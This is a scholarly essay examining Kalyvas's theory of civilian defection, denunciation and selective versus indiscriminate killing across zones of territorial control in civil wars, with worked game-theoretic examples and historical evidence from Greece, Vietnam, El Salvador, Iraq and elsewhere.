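Under total control, a person needs an extraordinary motive to defect. If the chance of capture is 90 percent, the gain from defecting has to be more than nine times the loss from capture, and at 99 percent, more than 99 times. Since capture may well mean death, hardly anybody values anything that highly, and Kalyvas concludes that only martyrs defect in such places.

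Suppose a village has 100 adults, of whom one is a potential martyr for the insurgents, six are committed supporters and the rest are ordinary villagers. One person defects in zone 1, seven in zone 2 and all 100 in zone 3. In a real village, the rise between zones 2 and 3 would be much more gradual, because villagers would differ in how much they value defection and some would firmly support the government. Even the seven defectors in zone 2 are a serious problem for the government, given that the Viet Cong were satisfied with one or two secret helpers in a hamlet.

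The chance of being caught defecting to the government runs the other way, from zero in zone 1 to 90 percent in zone 5. Where the two sides have equal control, each has only a 15 percent chance of catching someone who helps the other, so an ordinary villager may well help both. The farmer in Hiep Hoa who attended the midnight rally and voted the next morning did roughly this.

The calculus also casts doubt on the common assumption that joining a rebellion is always dangerous and so needs a special explanation. In zone 5, the insurgents are the local authorities, and the government can't punish anyone for helping them. William McNeill, who wrote about the Greek resistance army ELAS, thought its soldiers lived a good deal better than ordinary peasants and that a shortage of weapons was the main limit on its numbers.

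Kalyvas adds that the reward for defecting may vary. An armed actor is willing to offer more for help where it is weak, but it is also less able to deliver the reward there. In this example, doubling the ordinary villager's reward would not make defecting worthwhile in zone 2, because the expected gain would rise from 12 to only 24 while the expected loss would remain 40.

### Misjudged risks and short horizons

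Civilians don't know the value of *p*, and psychologists have found that people are generally bad at judging risks. Kalyvas accepts this but argues that the urge to survive can be a powerful corrective. He also cites experiments in which people overestimated their chances when an action might benefit them. When he asked villagers in Greece why people had informed on their neighbours despite a small risk of revenge, several made a similar point by citing how dangerously the locals drove.

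The effect of such mistakes depends on the zone. An ordinary villager in the example defects when the chance of capture is below about 17 percent. At parity the true chance is 15 percent, so a slight overestimate would keep the villager loyal. To defect in zone 1, the villager would have to mistake a 90 percent risk for one below 17 percent. Misjudgment could therefore make the pattern less clear in the middle zones while having little effect on the contrast between the extremes.

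Kalyvas also assumes in the model that people expect the present level of control to last. Someone who expects the other side back next month has a reason to refuse to collaborate today, however strong the local garrison is. He argues that people usually underestimate how long and how changeable a civil war will be, especially near the start. Former Huk rebels in the Philippines recalled that peasants had expected the revolt to be short. A British official who toured northern Greece in 1948 thought the peasants there lived very much from day to day.

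This reply is less convincing for the later stages of a war, and some of the evidence against it comes from Kalyvas himself. In February 1949, a British military attaché reported on areas of the Peloponnese that government troops had just taken from the rebels. The people were surly and suspicious for the first few days, but once they realised that the soldiers intended to stay this time, they cooperated much more, particularly by providing intelligence. These villagers had seen armies come and go, and they were plainly thinking about who would control the area in a month.

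### Conviction at mortal risk

El Salvador poses a harder problem for the survival assumption. In *Insurgent Collective Action and Civil War in El Salvador*, Wood (2003) asked why poor rural people had helped the rebels of the Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front (FMLN) when doing so could easily get them killed. The war killed more than 75,000 people, or about one Salvadoran in 56. For 1981, the Catholic archdiocese's human rights office in San Salvador counted 12,501 political murders. It knew what 6,718 of the victims did for a living, and 76 percent of those were *campesinos*, the rural poor.

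Neither material rewards nor the hope of protection explains why about a third of the campesinos who stayed still supported the insurgents. From about 1984, people in contested areas could farm abandoned land whether or not they helped the rebels, and for most of the war the FMLN could offer little protection from government forces there. Supporters who carried tortillas and information to the guerrillas risked their lives and, as Wood emphasises, stood to gain no more than neighbours who did nothing.

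Wood concluded from her interviews that moral and emotional motives were essential. Many people were outraged by the government's violence and wanted to defy it. Milan's blog post *Insurgent motivations in El Salvador, 1987-96* quotes a later passage in which Wood describes the "pleasure of agency", the pride people took in successfully asserting their interests and identity. She adds that taking part expressed their defiance even if victory was unlikely.

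That last point requires adding a term to the calculus. In Kalyvas's formula, defectors gain only if they avoid capture, but for someone who acts out of defiance, the act itself has a value, *m*, even if they are caught. That person defects when *m* + (1 − *p*)*i* > *pu*. In the example, an ordinary villager would need an *m* above 28 to defect in zone 2, and above 88 in zone 1. Moral motives can therefore produce considerable defection under dominant control, though total control still strongly deters it.

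Wood's own account suggests that the insurgents' supporters still responded to danger, since their collective action spread again as state terror declined. In September 1991, members of several cooperatives blocked the coastal highway to defend land they had occupied, which was less risky because journalists and United Nations observers were present. The Salvadoran evidence is therefore compatible with Proposition 1, but much less so with the idea that only a tiny minority will run serious risks. Control also can't explain why one campesino helped the rebels while two others in the same area did not.

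Kalyvas replies that the model makes no claim about motives. The gain from defecting, *i*, may come from ideology, revenge or spite, and the theory needs only to predict how the amount of defection varies from place to place. He adds that a stalemate late in the Salvadoran war kept violence low in the areas Wood studied and let people remain neutral. The first reply is reasonable, but if *i* can be anything, the calculus can fit any individual's decision after the fact. The claim that fewer people defect where the risk of capture is higher remains testable.

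### Services and harm

Berman, Felter and Shapiro, in *Small Wars, Big Data*, agree with Kalyvas that armed actors need information from civilians but give more weight to how those actors behave. They argue that people provide information when they are satisfied with the government's security and services.

Shaver and Shapiro (2016) tested part of this idea with declassified records of tips to the American-led Coalition in Iraq. They found that the number of tips fell after government forces accidentally killed civilians and rose after insurgents killed civilians. An accidental shooting at a checkpoint does not usually change who controls a neighbourhood, so control alone can't explain these changes.

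Fear for survival could produce this result as well as anger. Kalyvas's inequality implicitly gives loyal people a payoff of zero, as if they were safe. If government forces instead harm loyal villagers with probability *q*, a person defects when (1 − *p*)*i* − *pu* > −*qu*. In zone 2 of the example, defecting has an expected value of 12 − 40, or −28. If *q* is 30 percent, staying loyal has an expected value of −30, so even the ordinary villager defects. The killings have made loyalty almost as dangerous as defection, so they need not have made anyone angry.

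Kalyvas has a stronger reply on services. Delivering them generally requires control first, and he argues that most benefits are too small to offset a high risk of violent reprisal. He does not explain support by coercion alone, though, and in 2012 he listed political persuasion and the provision of goods among the instruments armed groups use to win it. His examples also show that armed groups' conduct matters. In part of Quezon province in the Philippines, a commander of the Communist New People's Army partly blamed his own side for the rise of anticommunist vigilantes, because the rebels had taxed people too heavily and mistreated some of them.

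The remaining disagreement is about how much conduct matters when control stays the same. Suppose the government opens a clinic in a zone 4 village, where its troops only visit. Kalyvas would expect few extra tips, since the patients would still have to live with the insurgents after the troops left. Berman and colleagues would presumably expect more, at least if people could pass on information without the insurgents finding out.

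## Why people denounce their neighbours, and what stops them

Kalyvas models denunciation separately from other kinds of collaboration because it makes enemies within the village. Someone who secretly carries rice to the guerrillas risks capture but may make no enemies at home, while someone who tells the soldiers that the miller carried the rice makes an enemy of the miller and probably of the miller's whole family. Kalyvas attributes the lack of denunciations at parity, where the two sides have equal control, to fear of the victim's relatives.

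### Names in exchange for violence

Denunciation works like a trade, in which civilians supply names and the armed actor does the killing that most of them can't or won't do. A British officer in Malaya described why this trade was hard to start. The army needed information from civilians to kill guerrillas, but civilians would help only once they were free of the guerrillas' terror, and the army couldn't free them without killing guerrillas.

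Armed actors can learn names in other ways, but Kalyvas argues that most work poorly in contested countryside. Captured documents and photographs are hard to interpret. Many of the writers he cites think that torture mainly produces false confessions, though he concedes that hard evidence is lacking and that nobody would use torture if it always failed. Paid informers can be very valuable, and by one account they supplied over two-thirds of the authorities' intelligence on the IRA. But they are expensive and easy to spot in a village. A neighbour who offers a name once costs little and attracts less attention.

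Defectors from the enemy's ranks are an important exception. In the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja, paramilitaries got their intelligence mainly from former guerrillas, according to research by Gonzalo Vargas that Kalyvas discussed in 2012. An armed actor with enough defectors as informants depends much less on whether civilians feel safe enough to denounce others.

### Loyalty and spite

Kalyvas distinguishes political denunciations, which people make mainly out of loyalty to a cause, from malicious ones, which they make for personal reasons. A student who worked for the Viet Cong said he had denounced his friends because he saw them as the enemy and wanted peace. In the Norwegian village of Telavåg, a woman told the Germans about visiting British agents after she learned she had not received her share of the coffee and other goods they brought. The Germans burned the village and deported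 all its men. Her information was correct, so a malicious denunciation can be true.

To outsiders, a denunciation driven by a private quarrel can look like political loyalty. Soviet propaganda celebrated the boy Pavlik Morozov for putting the state before his family by informing on his father. As Kalyvas recounts, a later investigation found that the father had left his wife and children for a younger woman in the same village. Pavlik may have acted out of resentment, or because he was prompted by his mother or by a cousin who wanted the father's job as chairman of the local soviet. Pavlik's uncles killed him in revenge in September 1932.

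Nobody knows how many denunciations are malicious and how many are political. The stigma is so strong that Kalyvas, during his fieldwork in Greece, met people who admitted to taking part in violence but nobody who openly admitted to denouncing anyone. Most accounts of denouncers' motives therefore come from other people, including victims' relatives, who may prefer to believe that a neighbour was jealous than that the victim was helping the enemy. Kalyvas considers malicious denunciations more likely than political ones. His anecdotes from many wars show that malicious denunciations are common, but they are weak evidence that these outnumber political ones.

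Almost every village has grudges, so grudges alone can't explain why denunciations vary from place to place or year to year. In the Guatemalan town of San Pedro, religious rivalries and political infighting went on for decades before 1980 without causing violence. Benjamin Paul and William Demarest, who studied the town, blamed the later killings on the army's recruitment of local agents and spies, who exploited those divisions.

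Solidarity may sometimes keep people silent. In Chimbal, also in Guatemala, almost nobody died under army occupation, although people died in all the surrounding towns. Many residents told the anthropologist John Watanabe that this was because they had been good Christians and had not denounced one another. Their explanation is flattering, but it may be true. Kalyvas doubts that solidarity is a reliable safeguard, because a few denouncers are enough to start the killing. He thinks fear does more to limit the number of denouncers.

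### How a victim's family can strike back

Suppose a government supporter in Vrysi names the miller, and soldiers shoot him. The miller's relatives will probably want revenge, but most people are unwilling to kill with their own hands, and most societies have no tradition of blood feuds that would oblige them to. It is easier for them to name the denouncer to the guerrillas, which Kalyvas calls counterdenunciation. Armed actors also have reason to prefer this to private revenge, since they want to decide who gets killed. The Chinese Communist Party, for example, put its district committees in charge of eliminating traitors and banned independent revenge killings.

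Counterdenunciation requires the victim's family to reach an armed actor able to kill the denouncer, and to feel reasonably safe from another round of retaliation. Both conditions depend on how much control each side has. In zone 2, the guerrillas visit only occasionally and may be unable to reach someone who sleeps near the garrison, while at parity they come most nights.

A Greek villager told Kalyvas that he had never denounced the leftists who caused his uncle's death, even though a right-wing authority was willing to listen, because partisans were still roaming around the village. In Vietnam, David Elliott found that the government's intelligence in the countryside first declined mainly because the government could no longer protect its agents. Informing for money was no longer worth the risk, and revenge had become much more dangerous for people with grudges against the revolution.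 This is good support for Kalyvas, because the government lost both kinds of denouncer when its protection failed, and greed and resentment seem unlikely to have faded at the same time.

Political Violence at a Glance's *Civilian Collaboration and Reprisals Behind Ukraine's Front Lines* (2022) applies the same reasoning to the Russian occupation. The more territory the occupiers hold, the less collaborators have to fear, which produces a stream of denunciations. The article also suggests that some local elites use the occupier's forces to remove political rivals, so private motives and protection may both matter there.

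Local committees can spread the responsibility for a denunciation, which makes it safer to offer a name. But their members have to live with the victims' families, and they can veto violence. In June 1944, the Germans arrested several men in Ermioni, a town of 2,212 people in the Argolid, for belonging to EAM, the insurgent organisation that had ruled the town. An assembly of eighty townspeople considered whether to hand over fifteen men and decided by secret vote to have more than half of them deported. The result surprised everyone. The secret ballot may help explain it, since people could act against their neighbours without the neighbours' families finding out. A smaller committee then sought advice in nearby Kranidi, where people had just learned that the Germans had shot six local men the town had handed over in a similar way. Ermioni freed all its prisoners, and when the rebels returned,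 the freed men interceded to prevent reprisals.

### Why anonymity is hard in a village

Denouncers usually want secrecy, and armed actors often try to provide it. In many wars, informers have worn hoods while pointing out people for soldiers to arrest, but disguises can fail. In one of the Greek villages that Kalyvas studied, the Germans brought a hooded informer to the central square, and so many villagers recognised him that he had to take the hood off. In Guatemala, relatives of a victim identified the masked members of a death squad.

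Even if nobody sees the denouncer, the victim's family can often guess who it was. They know who quarrelled with the victim over land or a marriage, and perhaps who saw the guerrillas at the door. Kalyvas notes that malicious denunciations are therefore easier to trace than purely political ones. A secret government sympathiser who has no quarrel with the miller can denounce him more safely than a jealous neighbour can.

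The armed actor's response can also give an informer away. *Corruption, Intimidation and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2013) models a similar problem, in which a corrupt official threatens a potential whistleblower. If the authorities rarely investigate without a complaint, an investigation is strong evidence that someone complained. The official can threaten to retaliate whenever an investigation occurs, and seldom has to do so because the threat keeps the whistleblower quiet. The authorities can make complaints safer by also investigating some people whom nobody has reported.

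An invented example shows how this helps. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone has reported a particular household to the army. If soldiers search every reported house and no others, a search proves that someone reported the household. If they also search one in five of the other houses, the chance that someone reported a searched house falls to about 36 percent.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel cite Britain's regulator of company accounts as a possible illustration. It used to investigate firms only after complaints. After it began investigating other firms too, complaints rose from an average of 4 a year to 50. They caution that other changes happened at around the same time.

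Iraqi soldiers used a similar trick in Aleze, a town north of Baghdad, after a woman whispered to them that her neighbour had talked of having grenades. They searched the neighbour's house, found nothing, and then made a show of searching hers as well. Searching extra houses can protect informers, but an army that shot people at random for the same purpose would lose the benefits of selective violence.

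### The two-villager game

Kalyvas models the decision to denounce as a game between two villagers. In the version used here, A supports the government and B supports the insurgents. Each can denounce the other, but only to their own side.

- *x* is the value to each villager of the other's death.
- *y* is the cost of one's own death, which Kalyvas assumes is greater than *x*.
- *p*<sub>A</sub> is the chance that the government kills B if A denounces B, and *p*<sub>B</sub> is the chance that the insurgents kill A if B denounces A.
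- *q*<sub>A</sub> is the chance that, after B's death, B's family gets A killed in return, and *q*<sub>B</sub> is the same risk for B. Each villager's risk falls as their own side's control rises. (Kalyvas's subscripts refer to the family that retaliates, so they are the other way round.)

If A denounces B and B does nothing, the government kills B with probability *p*<sub>A</sub>. A then gains *x* but loses *y* with probability *q*<sub>A</sub>. The other payoffs follow in the same way.

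| Who denounces | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | *p*<sub>A</sub>(*x* − *q*<sub>A</sub>*y*) | *p*<sub>A</sub>(*q*<sub>A</sub>*x* − *y*) |
| Only B | *p*<sub>B</sub>(*q*<sub>B</sub>*x* − *y*) | *p*<sub>B</sub>(*x* − *q*<sub>B</sub>*y*) |
| Both | The sum of A's two payoffs above | The sum of B's two payoffs above |

The book misprints some of these payoffs, for example by using one side's chance of success where the other side does the killing. The corrected versions above produce the equilibria that Kalyvas describes.

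Whatever B does, denouncing B changes A's expected payoff by *p*<sub>A</sub>(*x* − *q*<sub>A</sub>*y*). A should therefore denounce B if the risk of retaliation, *q*<sub>A</sub>, is below *x*/*y*. The value of *p*<sub>A</sub> affects how much A gains or loses but not whether denouncing is worthwhile.

Kalyvas uses *x* = 33 and *y* = 100 in a simulation, so the break-even risk is 33 percent. If a denunciation is certain to succeed and the risk of retaliation is 20 percent, the expected gain is 33 − 20 = 13. At a 50 percent risk, it is 33 − 50 = −17, so A keeps quiet.

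With two villagers, there are four possible equilibria:

| Equilibrium | Condition |
|---|---|
| Only A denounces | A's risk is below *x*/*y*, and B's is above it |
| Only B denounces | B's risk is below *x*/*y*, and A's is above it |
| Neither denounces | Both risks are above *x*/*y* |
| Both denounce | Both risks are below *x*/*y* |

The next table places these equilibria in the five zones. It uses Kalyvas's values for *x* and *y* but invented risks of retaliation, and it assumes that denunciations always succeed.

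| Zone | A's risk | A's gain from denouncing | B's risk | B's gain from denouncing | Who denounces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 28 | 95% | −62 | A |
| 2 | 20% | 13 | 80% | −47 | A |
| 3 | 50% | −17 | 50% | −17 | Neither |
| 4 | 80% | −47 | 20% | 13 | B |
| 5 | 95% | −62 | 5% | 28 | B |

Villagers have the strongest incentive to denounce people to A in zone 1, where there are few real defectors to name. Where the two sides have equal control, there are many defectors, but each villager would expect to lose by naming one. This silence also makes it safer to help both sides, because an armed actor that receives no denunciations has to find defectors itself.

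### When parity does not bring silence

Kalyvas compares the silence at parity to the mutual deterrence of nuclear powers. But the silence depends on his assumption, stated in a footnote, that *x* is less than *qy* when control is evenly split. If the risk of retaliation is 50 percent and the loss from death is 100, *x* must be below 50.

Suppose A and B hate each other enough to value the other's death at 60. At parity, each now expects to gain 60 − 50 = 10 by denouncing the other, so both do. Better protection can have the same effect. If *x* is still 33 but each side protects its supporters well enough to cut the risk to 30 percent, each villager expects to gain 33 − 30 = 3.

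A simple version of the game shows how much of the scale this affects. Each villager's risk of retaliation equals the other side's share of control, so A's risk is 40 percent where the government has 60 percent of control. (Kalyvas uses a curve rather than a straight line.) With *x* at 33, A denounces where the government's share is above 67 percent, B denounces where it is below 33 percent, and neither does in between. With *x* at 60, A denounces where the government's share is above 40 percent and B where it is below 60 percent, so both denounce between 40 and 60 percent, where neither did before.

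Kalyvas replies that mutual denunciation would require two strong quasi-states in the same place at the same time, which is very unlikely in a civil war. His argument about protection is persuasive, but it doesn't address grudges. The game gives everyone the same *x*, while in a real village a few people will hate a neighbour far more than the rest do, and Kalyvas stresses that a few denouncers are enough. It therefore seems safer to predict fewer denunciations at parity than none.

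He also points out that a village could stay peaceful despite mutual denunciation if each side protected its own supporters well enough. A lack of killings at parity therefore does not prove that people kept silent.

The game treats *q* as a given, but it depends on whether the victim's family chooses to retaliate, and they have to fear retaliation in turn. At parity, a family that valued the denouncer's death at only 33 would face the same expected loss of 17 and would do nothing, so their neighbours could denounce people without fear. The threat is credible only if a bereaved family values revenge at more than 50, even though hardly anyone valued a neighbour's death that highly before the killing. Grief and anger could easily raise the value that far, but then a single killing at parity, whatever its cause, could set off a series of denunciations.

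The payoffs can also count the same person's death twice. If both villagers denounce, A's payoff includes the full loss from being killed through B's denunciation, plus a further expected loss from retaliation by B's family. Correcting this can change the result. Suppose control is at parity, each denunciation succeeds 80 percent of the time, and A expects B to denounce. If A stays silent, A has an 80 percent chance of dying, and B has a 40 percent chance of dying through retaliation by A's family. If A also denounces B, both chances rise to 88 percent, treating the killings as independent. A then does better by denouncing, gaining 0.48 × 33, or about 16, from B's higher chance of death and losing 0.08 × 100, or 8, from A's own.

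In that case, A should denounce if B is going to, and B should reason likewise. Mutual silence is still an equilibrium, but so is mutual denunciation, and fear of the other villager could be enough to make both denounce. This resembles the security dilemma, whose prediction of violence at parity Kalyvas rejects. With these values, this situation arises only if a denunciation has a better than even chance of getting someone killed, which may be rare where neither side has more control than the other.

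### Recognition, access and time

Kalyvas's game assumes that the victim's family knows who denounced them. If families identify the denouncer only some of the time, the risk of retaliation shrinks in proportion. At parity in the numerical example, people stay silent only if families identify the denouncer at least 66 percent of the time. That rate may be realistic for a quarrel between neighbours in a small village, but it is less realistic for a political informer, or for the Iraqis who handed lists of names to American soldiers at checkpoints and drove away.

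People's trust in promises of secrecy may also depend on who makes them. For *Coethnic Bias and Wartime Informing* (2015), Lyall, Shiraito and Imai surveyed 2,700 Pashtuns and Tajiks in 100 Afghan villages about a programme that encouraged civilians to report insurgents. They randomly varied whether respondents heard that a Pashtun, a Tajik or the NATO-led force had endorsed it. Respondents, especially Tajiks, preferred to cooperate with members of their own ethnic group, even after the researchers adjusted for territorial control, past violence and economic aid. One explanation they offer is that people find a promise of anonymity more credible from their own group. The survey measured attitudes, not actual tips, but it suggests that two people under the same level of control can see the risk of informing differently.

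Lyall and colleagues attribute Kalyvas's prediction of silence at parity to people's uncertainty about which side will win. This is a plausible reason for silence, but the game's prediction doesn't depend on it. A and B would keep quiet at parity even if they were sure that control would stay evenly split for years.

The model also assumes that each villager can reach only one armed actor. This is sometimes roughly true, as on the Philippine island of Leyte during the Japanese occupation, where guerrillas recruited their supporters from the political faction that had lost the previous election, while the winners served the Japanese. But Kalyvas cites Alfred McCoy's finding that in the Western Visayas, also in the Philippines, members of the same prewar faction cooperated closely even when some were in the resistance and others in the Japanese-sponsored government. People with friends on both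 sides could presumably take an accusation to either.

Wider access could either increase or reduce denunciations. An insurgent supporter in zone 2 could denounce a rival to the government, which is the side more able to act. But the victim's family could retaliate by telling the government that the denouncer was secretly helping the insurgents. If this raised A's risk of retaliation in zone 2 from 20 percent to 40 percent, A's expected gain would fall from 13 to −7, and A would keep quiet. The game would then overestimate denunciation under dominant control.

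Finally, the game assumes that people expect control to stay as it is. This assumption is even stronger for denunciation than for defection, because a victim's family can wait for the other side to return. During the Greek Civil War, a Communist villager who supported the guerrillas was already worrying about what would happen once they had gone. The villager complained to a guerrilla who had put a local man on trial and beaten him: "You are leaving but we have to stay here."

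Suppose A lives in zone 2, where the risk of retaliation is 20 percent, but thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the village will soon pass to zone 4, where the risk is 80 percent. If the family gets one chance to retaliate, after any change of control, A's overall risk is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 80, or 44 percent. Denouncing B now has an expected value of 33 − 44, or −11. A will stay silent if the chance of a change in control is more than about 22 percent. In Vrysi, a denunciation led soldiers to shoot two villagers in March. By November, the village had come under dominant insurgent control, with the denouncer and the victims' families still living there.

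## When an armed actor kills, zone by zone

An armed actor that receives a name still has to decide whether to kill the person. In Kalyvas's theory, which begins with *A Theory of Irregular War I*, the actor uses violence if the benefit, *b*, is greater than the cost, *v*.

Killing a defector can tighten an armed actor's control. It removes one person who helps the enemy, but Kalyvas gives more weight to the people who hear about the killing and decide not to defect. The harm to the actor comes mostly from backlash. A killing may push people to the other side who had no intention of defecting, and it may alienate others who see it as gratuitous, even if they have little chance to defect. Backlash is worse where people can easily reach the rival and where obedience doesn't seem to keep them safe. A killing that looks selective therefore does the actor less harm than one that looks random.

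Suppose the village of Vrysi has 200 adults, and count *b* and *v* in people gained or lost (all numbers here are invented). In zone 2, a neighbour names the miller and soldiers shoot him. Ten people who were thinking of helping the guerrillas decide against it, and three of the miller's relatives start helping them. Since *b* is 10 and *v* is 3, the killing gains the soldiers more people than it loses them. At parity, the soldiers have no name, so they would have to shoot someone at random. That might scare two people into obedience, but it might also send twenty to the guerrillas, who come most nights and can offer protection. With *b* at 2 and *v* at 20, the soldiers do better not to shoot.

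### One village in five zones

Suppose that Vrysi passes through all five zones, starting in zone 1, under total government control. A garrison lives in the village, and its patrols and records let it catch almost anyone who helps the guerrillas. Everyone knows this, so hardly anyone helps them. Neighbours could safely denounce one another, but there are few real defectors to name, and the government has little to gain from killing. Any killing in zone 1 is more likely to come from the insurgents, who have no informants there and might, for example, bomb the market.

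In zone 2, the government's garrison is an hour's walk away. The government can no longer watch everyone, and a few villagers secretly feed the guerrillas. But government supporters still feel safe enough to inform on them, so the government has both defectors to deter and the information to identify them.

At parity, many villagers help both sides. Both armed actors badly want to know who is helping the other, and nobody tells them.

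In zone 4, the insurgents run the village and the government has only a few secret helpers. The insurgents' supporters name some of those helpers, and the insurgents kill them. The government has many enemies in Vrysi but nobody to identify them, so if it strikes at all, it shells the village. In zone 5, the insurgents have no defectors left, and the main danger to civilians is government bombing.

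| Zone | Defection | Denunciation | Selective killing | Indiscriminate killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very little to the insurgents | Safe, but mostly false | Very little | By insurgents, if any |
| 2 | Some, in secret, to the insurgents | To the government | High, by the government | By insurgents, but less likely than in zone 1 |
| 3 | High, to both sides | Very little | Very little | Unlikely |
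| 4 | Some, in secret, to the government | To the insurgents | High, by the insurgents | By the government, but less likely than in zone 5 |
| 5 | Very little to the government | Safe, but mostly false | Very little | By the government, if any |

Kalyvas's theory concerns where killings happen and who commits them, not how many people die in a given village or when. Killing can move a village from one zone to another. If the government's killings in zone 2 deter enough people, its control grows and Vrysi returns to zone 1. A village that is now peaceful under total control may therefore have had killings a year earlier.

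### Hypotheses 2 to 5

Kalyvas turns this pattern into four hypotheses:

- **Hypothesis 2:** The more control an actor has, the less likely it is to use violence of either kind. The government should not kill in zone 1, nor the insurgents in zone 5.
- **Hypothesis 3:** The less control an actor has, the less likely it is to use selective violence, and the more likely that any violence it does use is indiscriminate. This applies to the insurgents in zones 1 and 2 and to the government in zones 4 and 5.
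- **Hypothesis 4:** Where control is fragmented, the side with the advantage does most of the killing. That means the government in zone 2 and the insurgents in zone 4.
- **Hypothesis 5:** At parity, neither side is likely to kill selectively.

Read literally, Hypotheses 2 and 3 contradict each other. When the government's control rises from parity to dominance, Hypothesis 2 implies less violence of every kind, while Hypothesis 3 implies more selective violence. The predictions for each zone make the intended meaning clear. As the government gains control, its selective killing should rise from zone 3 to zone 2, then fall from zone 2 to zone 1.

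Suppose that five villages, one in each of zones 1 to 5, had 0, 10, 0, 10 and 0 selective killings. These figures would fit the theory perfectly, but a straight line through them would be flat, so a researcher who tested only for a steady rise or fall across the zones would conclude that control had no effect.

Kalyvas also infers that, other things being equal, the deadliest wars should be those in which control keeps changing hands, because more villages then spend time in zones 2 and 4. A long stalemate may kill far fewer civilians than an equally long war of advances and retreats. He thinks such a war can last only if both sides get a lot of foreign help. Total deaths are a poor test of the theory, since a high toll could come from frequent shifts in control or from heavy indiscriminate violence.

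### Where to expect indiscriminate violence

Indiscriminate violence should be most common where an actor knows least about who is helping its enemy. For the government, that is zone 5 and, to a lesser extent, zone 4. In 2004, Kalyvas argued that armed actors resort to indiscriminate violence because it takes much less effort than selective violence, especially when they lack information and resources. Shelling a village takes a few minutes, whereas finding out who there feeds the guerrillas may take months and a network of agents.

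This prediction doesn't follow from comparing *b* with *v*. The model assumes that indiscriminate violence usually backfires, and Kalyvas uses this to explain why neither side should use it at parity. The same reasoning seems to rule it out in zones 4 and 5. One possible reply is that the government has few supporters left to lose there. Kalyvas's own explanation is that armed actors mistakenly use indiscriminate violence because it looks easy at first and its drawbacks become clear only later.

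This explanation leads to Hypothesis 1, that armed actors should gradually move from indiscriminate to selective violence as they learn. The German army in Greece moved in this direction even though Nazi ideology and a shortage of troops both favoured indiscriminate killing. After reprisals in December 1943 killed more than 1,300 villagers, German commanders received orders to look for the actual perpetrator first and to treat reprisals as a second resort. Junior officers lost the authority to order reprisals. The army never fully carried out these orders, but in 1944 it relied increasingly on Greek auxiliaries, who knew the villages and could pick out particular families.

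Insurgents usually have better local information than the government, so Kalyvas expects them to use less indiscriminate violence. The exceptions should be places where they lack information, such as cities under government control. For the same reason, he expects insurgents who use suicide attacks as a deterrent against civilians to switch to selective killing as they gain territory.

The model gives stronger grounds for its prediction about selective killing than for its prediction about indiscriminate killing. The prediction about selective killing follows from what each side and its supporters stand to gain, but the one about indiscriminate killing depends on how long armed actors take to learn from their mistakes, which the model doesn't include.

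### Why killing is rare at parity and under total control

As Kalyvas puts it, neither armed actors nor civilians use violence where they would most like to. Armed actors have the strongest reasons to kill at parity (zone 3), but neighbours there don't inform on each other. Kalyvas therefore expects a zone 3 village to be comparatively peaceful for civilians, even though it is the closest thing to a front line in an irregular war. Under total control, neighbours can inform safely, but the armed actor has little reason to listen.

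Kalyvas argues that the prediction for total control holds even if denouncing a neighbour is safest in zone 1 and people with grudges have reason to flood the government with accusations that could get people killed. In his account, the government knows that hardly anyone defects there, so it assumes that most accusations are false and ignores them. After a few rounds of this, people stop making them.

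A hypothetical example shows why most of the accusations would be false. Suppose villagers who feel safe denounce half of all defectors and, out of spite or error, one in twenty of everyone else. In zone 1, Vrysi has two defectors among its 200 adults.

| Zone | Defectors | True accusations | False accusations | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 2 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 44% |

The villagers are equally spiteful in both zones, but an accusation is almost five times as likely to be true in zone 2. If the government shot everyone the villagers named in zone 1, it would kill eleven people to eliminate one defector, whom its patrols would probably have caught anyway.

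This explains why a government should ignore accusations in zone 1, but not why people would stop making them. Accusations continued in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union even though both states were firmly in control. In 1941, Gestapo headquarters in Berlin wrote to its offices about husbands and wives who were denouncing each other for private reasons, and new rules required them to state under oath whether they were getting divorced. Soviet officials knew that peasants were using denunciations to pursue village feuds, and the historian François-Xavier Nérard found that people who made false accusations under Stalin faced few or no consequences.

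In a footnote to his chapter, Kalyvas allows for violence under total control but expects most of it to be nonlethal, such as imprisonment, or to serve other purposes, such as punishing criminals. A government with a police station in the village can arrest a suspect and investigate. In zone 2, it may not get another chance to catch him. Total control could therefore reduce killing even if accusations continued.

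### How killing innocent people can still deter

Even in zone 2, more than half of the accusations in the example are false. Armed actors usually know about this problem. An American officer in Iraq complained that only one in a hundred tips from Iraqi intelligence had worked out. Some punish false accusers, as the German army did with public whippings in parts of the occupied Soviet Union. But Kalyvas found few cases of armed actors checking accusations effectively outside areas they fully controlled. Many preferred to risk killing innocent people. "Better to kill mistakenly than release mistakenly" was a popular slogan among some Vietnamese insurgents.

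The American-backed Phoenix Program in South Vietnam is the best-documented case. Its staff pooled intelligence on secret Viet Cong agents so that government forces could capture, kill or win over particular people. In *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars* (2007), Kalyvas and Kocher analysed the programme's database of 73,697 suspects, 15,438 of whom died. From 1971, staff labelled a suspect "confirmed" if at least three independent sources, or one irrefutable source, identified them as an agent. Government forces killed 4.5 percent of confirmed suspects and 20 percent of unconfirmed ones.

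Kalyvas and Kocher attribute this to the fact that real agents had warnings, bunkers and safe houses, while innocent people had no reason to hide. They estimate that the programme killed at least 4.7 innocent people for every agent, assuming, among other simplifications, that confirmation itself did not affect an agent's chance of survival.

That estimate could be wrong if confirmation took time, since suspects who died early would never have been confirmed. Kalyvas and Kocher reply that the staff kept collecting information about prisoners, yet confirmed a smaller share of them than of the dead. Their reply is reasonable, but the database doesn't record when each name was added. Some of the dead may have been listed only after soldiers killed them, in which case those killings may not have been selective.

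In his 2006 book, Kalyvas presents Phoenix as a clear example of a campaign that was inaccurate but effective. The 2007 article, however, notes that the data needed to measure the programme's effect on recruitment are missing, and suggests in a footnote that Phoenix was counterproductive. Phoenix is good evidence that a campaign meant to be selective can kill many innocent people, but these doubts make it weak evidence that such a campaign still deters.

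The IRA's campaign against informers in the early 1920s is a more persuasive example. The historian Peter Hart compared the IRA's victims with British intelligence records and found that very few had informed, while most of the real informers had escaped suspicion. A 1921 British intelligence report stated that only one of the people killed as informers had given the authorities any information. But the British concluded that the campaign had been highly effective. They were in a good position to know who their informers were, though they may have welcomed an excuse for their poor intelligence.

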